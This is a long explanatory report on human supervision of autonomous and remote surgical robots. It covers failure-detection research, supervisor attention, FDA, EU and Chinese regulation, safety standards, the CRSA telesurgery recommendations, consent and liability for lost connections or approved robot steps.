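Some researchers want the robot to alert a supervisor when it is likely to fail, so that nobody has to watch it constantly. This mainly helps the supervisor notice a problem, though an early alert also gives them more time to take over.

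Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, built a failure detection system for a research da Vinci robot that pulled pieces of chicken and beef into a chosen shape. Five neural networks, trained on the same simulated examples but from different random starting points, each proposed the next movement. If the proposals differ widely, the situation is probably unlike the training data.

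The amount of disagreement among the five proposals predicted failure poorly, but the change in disagreement after the first movement predicted it much better. The proposals usually moved closer together when the task was going to succeed, and converged less when it was going to fail. If the disagreement had not shrunk enough, the robot stopped and a person finished the task by teleoperation.

In 40 tests, the robot working alone would have failed 21 times. When the system used only the networks' disagreement about position, it asked for help in 19 of those 21 cases. It also asked for help in four of the 19 tests in which it would have succeeded alone. A version that also checked disagreement about rotation missed only one failure but raised nine false alarms. With either version, at least 95% of the tasks succeeded, counting those that a person completed. The researchers did not measure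 how quickly the person responded.

The false alarms would matter more with a better robot. If the robot failed in one task in 100 and the alarm worked as well as the position-only version did, there would be ten failures in 1,000 tasks, and the alarm would catch nine. It would also raise about 208 false alarms, or 23 for every real one. A surgeon might soon start dismissing alarms without looking. *The digital scalpel* argues that surgeons are more likely to trust AI too much than too little, but an alarm that is nearly always wrong could lead them to trust it too little.

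The system can also fail without raising an alarm, because five networks that learned from the same examples may share a misconception and agree on a wrong answer. When the alarm does sound, it alerts the surgeon to a problem without identifying it. A setting that works for one task may also not suit another. When the robot worked alongside a human-controlled arm, the position check triggered seven requests for help in ten trials, although only one trial needed it.

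*STITCH* (2024) describes a suturing robot that reduces how much the supervisor has to do when intervening. In one version of the test, the robot could ask the supervising surgeon for help up to twice. The surgeon made a single movement to return the needle, thread and instruments to a safe arrangement, then gave control straight back. A small, familiar intervention like this is easier to understand and practise than taking over a whole operation. However, it works only for failures that one movement can fix, and an operation on a patient can't stop just because the robot has used up its two requests.

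### Approval, monitoring software and one robot each

If the surgeon must approve each step, they can take as much time as they need, and they clearly have authority because the robot does nothing without their consent. This adds little time if the steps are well chosen. For example, checking each of 20 stitches for five seconds adds less than two minutes.

The weak point is that the surgeon may stop paying attention. After approving 200 good stitches, a surgeon may approve the next one out of habit, much as the radiologists went along with bad suggestions. Smaller steps make each approval easier to judge but require more approvals, which encourages the habit. The system could test for this by occasionally showing an obviously wrong plan, which it would not carry out even if approved, and recording whether the surgeon rejects it. This would measure attention directly, but it would also teach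 surgeons that some wrong plans are harmless tests.

Monitoring software can watch for errors continuously, without the lapses in attention that people have. If it can stop the robot by itself, it can do so within a small fraction of a second, faster than any person could. Researchers have also worked on such monitoring for teleoperation, for example in *Runtime Detection of Executional Errors in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2022).

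The value of a program that monitors the robot depends on how independent it is of the robot's own software. Suppose the robot makes a dangerous error in one operation in 1,000 and the monitor misses 5% of errors. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the error, a dangerous error goes undetected in one operation in 20,000. But if a fifth of the errors have a cause that also makes the monitor miss them, such as swollen bowel that both programs misread, this happens in about one operation in 4,200. A monitor with its own sensors and training data, made by different people, is therefore much more useful than a second copy of the robot's software. A good monitor can also make the surgeon less watchful. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* counts it as automation bias when someone fails to act because no alert has sounded.

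Limiting each supervisor to one robot mostly protects their ability to see and understand what is happening. Suppose each robot needs attention 5% of the time and one surgeon supervises four. When one robot needs help, there is a 14% chance that at least one of the other three does too, so a patient has to wait. Thompson and colleagues include this risk in their mathematics. They count a false alarm as a possible cause of failure because it may draw the supervisor away from another patient or robot.

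Limiting each surgeon to one robot at a time removes much of the economic case for autonomy. A surgeon who must watch one robot all the time can't treat more patients unless the robot works faster than a surgeon, which STAR did not. The limit also doesn't guarantee attention, because a surgeon supervising one reliable robot has little to do and may start to teach, talk or look at a phone. Hospitals could reasonably let a surgeon prepare several plans in advance but supervise only one robot while it is touching a patient.

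### Protecting the patient or taking the blame

Some critics think human supervision of autonomous machines mainly provides someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In her account, the person closest to the machine takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

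The cutter that is 0.2 seconds from a nerve fits this description. Requiring a surgeon to watch it would not protect the patient, but after an injury, people could blame the surgeon for having been the one watching. That would be unfair regardless of who was legally liable.

Supervision in name only could also mislead patients. In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, all the participants expected their surgeon to be physically present even if the robot did the work, and to step in if necessary. A surgeon who is present but cannot react in time meets only the first expectation, and the patient has no way to tell.

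The opposing view is that supervision works when engineers design the task around what a person can do. STAR's operator could see a badly aimed stitch, knew what to do about it, and had time because the robot waited. A surgeon who checks a bone-cutting plan against a landmark before the cutter starts is also doing a job people do well, and neither task requires fast reflexes or an hour of unbroken attention.

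Both views are right, but about different tasks, and the four conditions show which tasks fit each view. Supervision can protect a patient when the robot is slow or pauses at the right moments, its errors are visible, and the surgeon can still repair them. It does little when the robot cuts quickly near something vital, or when the error is a misalignment that doesn't show on the screen. For those tasks, a manufacturer should have to show that the robot is safe without relying on the supervisor's reactions. Where it does rely on them, it should publish how many planted errors ordinary surgeons caught, including at the end of a long day.

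## What regulators and surgical societies require

A regulator usually has to authorise a surgical robot before hospitals can buy it. Other rules cover the surgeon's licence, the patient's consent and compensation after an injury. Most of these rules are designed for a surgeon who is in the same room as the patient and controls every movement, so they fit telesurgery and autonomous surgery poorly.

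### How a robot reaches the American market

The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. Authorisation is usually through 510(k) clearance, which compares a new device with one already on sale. The da Vinci X and Xi received this clearance as Class II devices in May 2024. Innolitics' *da Vinci Xi Surgical System (IS4000); da Vinci X Surgical System (IS4200)* (2024) records that Intuitive used insurance claims to compare survival after robotic and non-robotic prostate removal.

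A new type of device needs a De Novo authorisation, to which the FDA can attach conditions. According to a panel question in SRS (2024), a meeting agenda of the Society of Robotic Surgery, the conditions in recent authorisations of surgical robots have included training programmes for users.

The first robot for routine telesurgery would probably have to take the De Novo route. The FDA can clear a device for its similarity to an existing one only if its new technology doesn't raise different safety questions, and dependence on a network raises several. But once that robot was on the market, competitors could cite it as their predecessor, and small changes could accumulate from one device to the next.

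The third route is an investigational device exemption, which lets doctors use an unauthorised device on volunteers in a study. If the device is high-risk, both the FDA and an ethics board must approve the study plan. The exemption does not allow the manufacturer to sell the device for general use.

### Telesurgery in the United States is still research

As of early December 2026, no robot appears to have FDA authorisation for routine telesurgery. The prostate operation between two Florida hospitals that October took place under an exemption. According to WDBO's *An AdventHealth surgeon successfully performed remote telesurgery on a patient* (2026), AdventHealth, which runs both hospitals, said the exemption did not mean that the FDA had approved or cleared the system for this use, or that anyone had established its safety and effectiveness.

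The study, which uses MicroPort's Toumai robot, examines several of the failures that matter most in telesurgery. EconoTimes' *Florida Surgeon Performs Robotic Prostatectomy From 35 Miles Away* (2026) reports that the researchers are tracking alarms, fallback procedures, network performance and cybersecurity, among other measures.

An earlier exemption covered ten operations between Florida and Angola. Patel, the surgeon who led them, describes them as the first human trial of transcontinental robotic telesurgery to begin in the United States. Veeva's *Exploring the Potential of Robotic Telesurgery in Remote Settings* describes what appears to be the same trial, a ten-patient feasibility study of a MicroPort robot with no comparison group. Even ten operations without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

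In September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers of surgical robots should submit. The 50-page draft covers stability, latency, instrument control, software, cybersecurity, clinical data and training (Kelly, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, 2026). It appears to be the FDA's first formal guidance on the subject, according to the insurer Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026).

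However, the draft excludes remotely operated and autonomous robots, although the FDA thinks some of its advice may be relevant to them. The draft counts a robot as remote if the console is outside the patient's operating room. A surgeon next door, who could reach the patient in seconds, would be in the same category as one in Angola. A later rule for remote systems would need to account for how long the surgeon takes to reach the table.

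Manufacturers and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices and to answer questions about animal testing and simulation (RAPS, *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*). Surgical robots are also among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

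The FDA dealt with remote and autonomous robots separately, at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. Its announcement, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), invited manufacturers, clinicians and patients to help the agency decide how to weigh the benefits and risks. The agenda included terminology, so the FDA had not yet settled what to call these machines.

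### China and Europe

China's device regulator has approved a robotic system for remote surgery, according to *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery*, the consensus statement of the Clinical Robotic Surgery Association (CRSA). The statement cites more than 500 remote operations on people worldwide, with no reported deaths, and describes the method as safe when experts perform it. Even if all 500 patients survived, the true death rate could be as high as 0.6%, and hospitals have not published every operation.

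Approval of the robot does not determine how two hospitals should work together. China's 2018 national telemedicine rules require the hospitals to sign an agreement that includes how they will share the risk of harm, and to obtain the patient's written consent. But these rules cover remote consultation and diagnosis, not remote surgery. In January 2026, the agency that runs China's public health insurance issued pricing guidance with a separate charge for remote surgical assistance. This gives hospitals a way to bill for the work but does not guarantee that insurance will cover it.

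In the European Union, a surgical robot needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. An independent organisation called a notified body checks the manufacturer's evidence that the robot is safe for its stated purpose. The regulation has no separate category for telesurgery, so this check covers remote use only if the manufacturer includes it in that purpose.

Some European hospitals are starting by using remote surgery for only part of an operation. Tundra Space's *Implementation Of A Telesurgery Program At A Referral Center For Robotic Surgery* describes a planned Italian study in which a remote surgeon would use a Toumai robot for chosen steps of prostate and bowel operations. The study had not begun recruiting when the entry appeared.

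### The European duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the nearest thing to a law on supervising autonomous robots. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The supervisor must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
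- ignore or override it
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar

Another article requires the hospital to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, these duties cover most of what a supervisor needs to prevent an injury, but they do not mention the time needed to react. If a cutter reaches a nerve in 0.2 seconds, a trained supervisor with a clear display and a working stop button would still be too late. A regulator could argue that oversight of such a robot is not "effective", but the Act gives no test of effectiveness.

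The duty does not yet apply to surgical robots. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as August 2028, and in December it also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which Article 14 would no longer apply to them directly.

The Act would not cover many surgical robots anyway. An ordinary teleoperated robot makes no decisions for Article 14 to cover. A bone-cutting robot might also be excluded if its software only follows rules that engineers wrote, because such programs don't meet the Act's definition of AI. HYDROS, the prostate robot whose software uses AI to propose where to cut, would be much more likely to qualify. The Act would then treat the two robots differently although both cut tissue by themselves while a surgeon watches, and the one it doesn't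 cover might be more dangerous.

### What the safety standard covers

The main technical standard for surgical robots is IEC 80601-2-77, first published in 2019. It adds requirements to the general standard for electrical medical equipment, IEC 60601-1. Manufacturers usually convince regulators that a machine is safe by following standards like these, although the standards are not laws.

The basic principle is that a single fault must not endanger the patient. If a joint sensor breaks or the power fails, the robot must not make a dangerous movement. The manufacturer also has to identify the functions that the patient's safety depends on and show that they keep working. IEC 80601-2-77 extends this to equipment used with the robot, such as the generator for an electric scalpel.

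If equipment depends on a network, the general standard requires the manufacturer to tell the hospital what the network must do and what dangers its failure could cause. The hospital then has to provide that network. This division is sensible, but the manufacturer tests the robot, a telecommunications company runs the line and the hospital trains the local surgeon, so there may be no test of the robot, line and surgeon together.

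The general standard also requires manufacturers to study how people use the equipment. For a robot with a stop button, this normally means asking surgeons to respond to a simulated emergency. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 participants from each user group.

Such a test can expose a badly placed button, but it is much less useful for estimating how often a supervisor would fail. If all 15 surgeons stopped the robot in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%. A short test in which participants expect something to go wrong is also poor evidence of how a surgeon would respond after watching a reliable robot for two hours.

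### Professional recommendations

Surgical societies have filled some of the gaps for telesurgery. The Japan Surgical Society's guidelines recommend back-up lines from different companies. Technical guidelines from an industry group (Wang, Buehler and colleagues, June 2025) define latency and set out security measures. The Society of Robotic Surgery published recommendations in July 2025, and the CRSA published its own in July 2026.

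The CRSA's recommendations are the most specific about staff and emergencies. The table shows what *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery* requires and what it leaves to hospitals.

| Subject | Recommendation | Left to the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Total delay under 300 ms, ideally under 200 ms | How long a higher delay is tolerable |
| Network | Working 99.999% of the time, with automatic switching to a back-up | The longest acceptable single outage |
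| Local surgeon | Able to do the operation or control bleeding; in the room for critical parts of high-risk operations, otherwise on site | How quickly the surgeon must arrive |
| Rehearsal | Simulated bleeding, network failure and removal of the robot, before the programme starts and periodically afterwards | What counts as passing |
| Consent | Explain the set-up, each person's role, the network risks, the alternatives and the emergency plan | Whether to state the local surgeon's experience |
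| Stopping | A joint emergency plan, with a named decision-maker for each kind of emergency | The point at which to stop or hand over |

The latency limit covers the whole delay from the surgeon's hand movement to the image on the screen, so it is stricter than it may look. The Orlando–Shanghai pig operations, with an estimated total latency of about 380 ms, would have been well over it. Unlike the industry guidelines, the CRSA guidelines give a number, so hospitals can check their latency against it before they start.

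A network that works 99.999% of the time is down for about five minutes a year, and all five minutes could come during one operation. That level of reliability is also hard to achieve. Even two lines that are each down 0.1% of the time would together narrowly miss it if one failure in a hundred affected both.

The rule on the local surgeon is weaker than the practice in Florida, where a qualified surgeon stayed with the patient. The CRSA experts call an operation high-risk if the chance of major bleeding that requires a transfusion is above 1.5%. They cite a transfusion rate of 1.3% for robotic prostate removal, so the local surgeon could be elsewhere in the building during that operation. In São Paulo, a cable came loose near the end of a robotic prostate removal, and the surgeon at the bedside took over. If that surgeon had needed five minutes to arrive, a patient losing 100 millilitres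 of blood a minute would have lost half a litre by then.

The CRSA experts describe gallbladder removal as low-risk, but one of the large studies they cite found a transfusion rate of 2%, which is above their own threshold. Hospitals could therefore staff the operation differently depending on whether they follow the experts' description or the threshold.

There is no general rule for when to stop a remote operation because of a poor connection. The CRSA experts say that a surgeon should consider the state of the network before starting a risky step, such as cutting or repairing a large vessel. The team that operated between Shanghai and Kuwait set a precise limit that everyone knew, allowing high latency for up to five minutes before a handover. That may be too long during a difficult step.

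### Who wrote the recommendations

Companies that stand to profit from telesurgery helped write these documents. Sovato's *Industry Collaboration* lists ten people who wrote the technical guidelines. Nine work for companies, including Intuitive, Medtronic, Johnson & Johnson and Sovato, which sets up remote surgery programmes. The tenth, the surgeon Yuman Fong, led the CRSA statement and sits on Sovato's advisory board.

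Employees of MicroPort, Medtronic, Johnson & Johnson, Virtual Incision and Sovato also helped write the CRSA document. Their knowledge is useful because few other people know how these robots behave on a poor connection. But the CRSA panel based its technical recommendations mainly on the earlier industry document, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

To limit bias, the CRSA had a jury of ten people without expertise in remote surgery, including a patient advocate, watch the debate and review every recommendation. The jury approved all 21, but two fell short of the CRSA's threshold of 80% support among the experts. One said that hospitals should use the document to judge whether they are ready (78%), and the other concerned liability (76%).

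### Licences, consent and what patients accept

A surgeon operating remotely may need permission to practise in two places. In the United States, doctors generally need a licence in the state where the patient is. The October operation did not require a second state licence because both hospitals were in Florida. Patel and his colleagues obtained Chinese licences before operating on patients in China.

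EU law takes almost the opposite approach, since a 2011 directive treats telemedicine as care provided in the doctor's country. But in a 2025 case about dental treatment, the EU's Court of Justice limited telemedicine to care given entirely at a distance. Telesurgery with a local team at the table may therefore not qualify, in which case the patient's country could have its own requirements.

The patient also has to agree. The CRSA recommendations say the consent discussion should cover why the team wants to operate remotely and what the alternatives are, such as travel to the surgeon. One of Patel's ten principles for telesurgery adds that patients should be told about its economics. Neither set explicitly requires the team to tell patients whether the local surgeon could complete the operation. Patients have good reason to ask, because a handover could mean losing a whole kidney instead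 of part of one.

In 2006, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that doctors using a new method must tell patients, before they consent, that it may carry unknown risks. The patient in the case had sued over nerve damage after a hip replacement with Robodoc, an early bone-cutting robot. The patient still lost, because the doctors had warned about nerve damage. The same reasoning would apply well to telesurgery, whose failure rate nobody knows precisely.

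There is little evidence on what the public accepts. The Pew Research Center surveyed about 11,000 American adults in December 2022 and found that 59% would not want an AI-driven robot to do parts of their surgery, while 40% would. Attitudes may have changed since then, as AI has become far more common. The question was also about a robot working partly by itself, so the answers don't apply to telesurgery.

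The nine withdrawals from the randomised Chinese trial may be more informative than a survey about whether patients accept telesurgery. Five of the nine patients had been assigned to local surgery, so distance cannot have been the only reason. The CRSA experts believe that telemedicine during the pandemic made people more willing to accept remote surgery, which is plausible, although a video call with a doctor demands much less of a patient than an operation does.

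Patients expect their surgeon to be in the room. Telesurgery can meet that expectation only if they accept the local surgeon as theirs, so it would help if they met both the local and the remote surgeon beforehand.

### Who answers for a lost connection

Suppose the network fails while a remote surgeon is repairing a kidney. The back-up line doesn't start, the robot holds still, and the local surgeon takes six minutes to reach the second console. The patient loses a lot of blood and later sues.

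No published judgment appears to cover such a case, so a court would have to apply ordinary law. Doctors and hospitals are generally liable if their failure to take reasonable care caused the injury. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defective product or an inadequate warning.

| Party | When a claim would be strong | When it would be weak |
|---|---|---|
| Remote surgeon | Began a risky step although the connection was already poor | The connection was good until it failed |
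| Local surgeon | Was slow or lacked skills the role required | Responded as the plan required |
| Hospitals | Had no tested back-up, rehearsal or available surgeon | Followed accepted guidance |
| Network operator | Broke a promise about reliability or separate cables | The contract limits its liability, or a third party cut the cable |
| Manufacturer | The alarm, back-up switching or fail-safe state did not work | The robot stopped safely and the warnings were clear |

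In this case, the patient's hospital may bear the most responsibility. If a surgeon in the room would have taken control within one minute, the decision to let that surgeon wait elsewhere caused the other five minutes of bleeding. The hospital could argue that the CRSA recommendations allowed the surgeon to wait elsewhere. Courts often give weight to professional guidance, so a permissive staffing rule could make it harder for the patient to win.

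The CRSA experts recommend that all members of the team share liability, and that the remote surgeon's share depend on directing the operation, whether or not that surgeon is moving the instruments. This helps a patient who cannot tell who made the mistake. But their definition of the team includes nurses and leaves out the manufacturer and the network operator, so, taken literally, a nurse would share liability for a failed network connection while the company running it would not. Patel's approach is better because it includes hospitals, manufacturers and telecommunications companies. Making each party liable for the safeguards it controls would be fairer still.

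In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, a da Vinci robot malfunctioned during an ordinary prostate removal, and the team finished without it. A US federal court rejected the patient's claim against the manufacturer, Intuitive, in 2009 because he had no expert evidence that a defect had caused his injuries.

In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had a duty to warn not only the surgeon but also the hospital that bought the robot. Telesurgery involves two hospitals to warn, and the patient's hospital has the greater need to know what happens when the network fails.

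The authorisation route also affects liability. The US Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) blocks many claims over devices that have gone through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. Most surgical robots reach the market through 510(k) clearance instead, which generally offers no such protection.

In Europe, patients should soon find it easier to prove a defect. A new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. Robots on the market before that date remain under the old rules. Under the new ones, courts can order a company to disclose evidence, which matters because the best evidence about an outage will usually be in logs that belong to the manufacturer or the network operator. Courts can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

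### Who answers for a step the surgeon approved

Approving a robot's plan makes the surgeon responsible for judging it, but shouldn't make them responsible for everything the robot does afterwards. If a surgeon approves a proposed cut beside a nerve and the nerve is injured, the surgeon is responsible for the decision to approve the cut, but not necessarily for how the robot made it.

If the plan on the screen visibly crossed the nerve, a careful surgeon would have rejected it, so the patient has a strong claim against a surgeon who accepted it. The manufacturer may share the blame if its software often produced bad plans or displayed them unclearly.

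If the surgical plan was sound and the robot departed from it, the manufacturer is the natural defendant. It might argue that the surgeon should have pressed the stop button, but that depends on whether the surgeon had time to do so. If the cutter reached the nerve before anyone could react, a court should not treat the button as a safeguard.

Fault is hardest to assign when the plan is misaligned, because the screen doesn't show the error. If the surgeon skipped a landmark check that the instructions required, the fault is mainly the surgeon's. If the surgeon did check and the error was too small to notice, the fault may lie with the tracking system, or with whoever knocked a marker loose. Nobody can settle this without a record of the alignment, the surgeon's checks and the robot's movements, so hospitals should insist that the robot keeps one.

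### Naming a supervisor or testing one

Most of these rules make sure that somebody is in charge. The FDA's draft guidance covers robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. The AI Act requires hospitals to assign a competent person to oversee the system, and the CRSA experts want a named decision-maker for each emergency. Naming someone prevents each surgeon from assuming the other will act, but it doesn't show that the named person can act in time.

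Some rules come closer to requiring a test. Human-factors studies check whether surgeons can use the controls, FDA training conditions can require surgeons to practice before using a new robot, and the CRSA recommendations call for simulated network failures. But the CRSA set no time limit for the local surgeon to gain control, so a hospital could run a simulation in which this took ten minutes and still meet the recommendation.

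Aviation regulators are stricter. To certify a large airliner, the manufacturer generally has to show that everyone on board can get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. A comparable rule for telesurgery would require the team to cut every communication line without warning during a simulated operation, and would set a maximum time for the local surgeon to control the bleeding. For an autonomous robot, the regulator could require supervisors to catch a minimum share of planted errors before they cause harm. The right limits would differ between a stitch and a cut beside an artery, so the FDA would have to set them for each task. Its draft guidance does not yet cover either kind of robot, so the agency could include such tests when it writes the rules for them.
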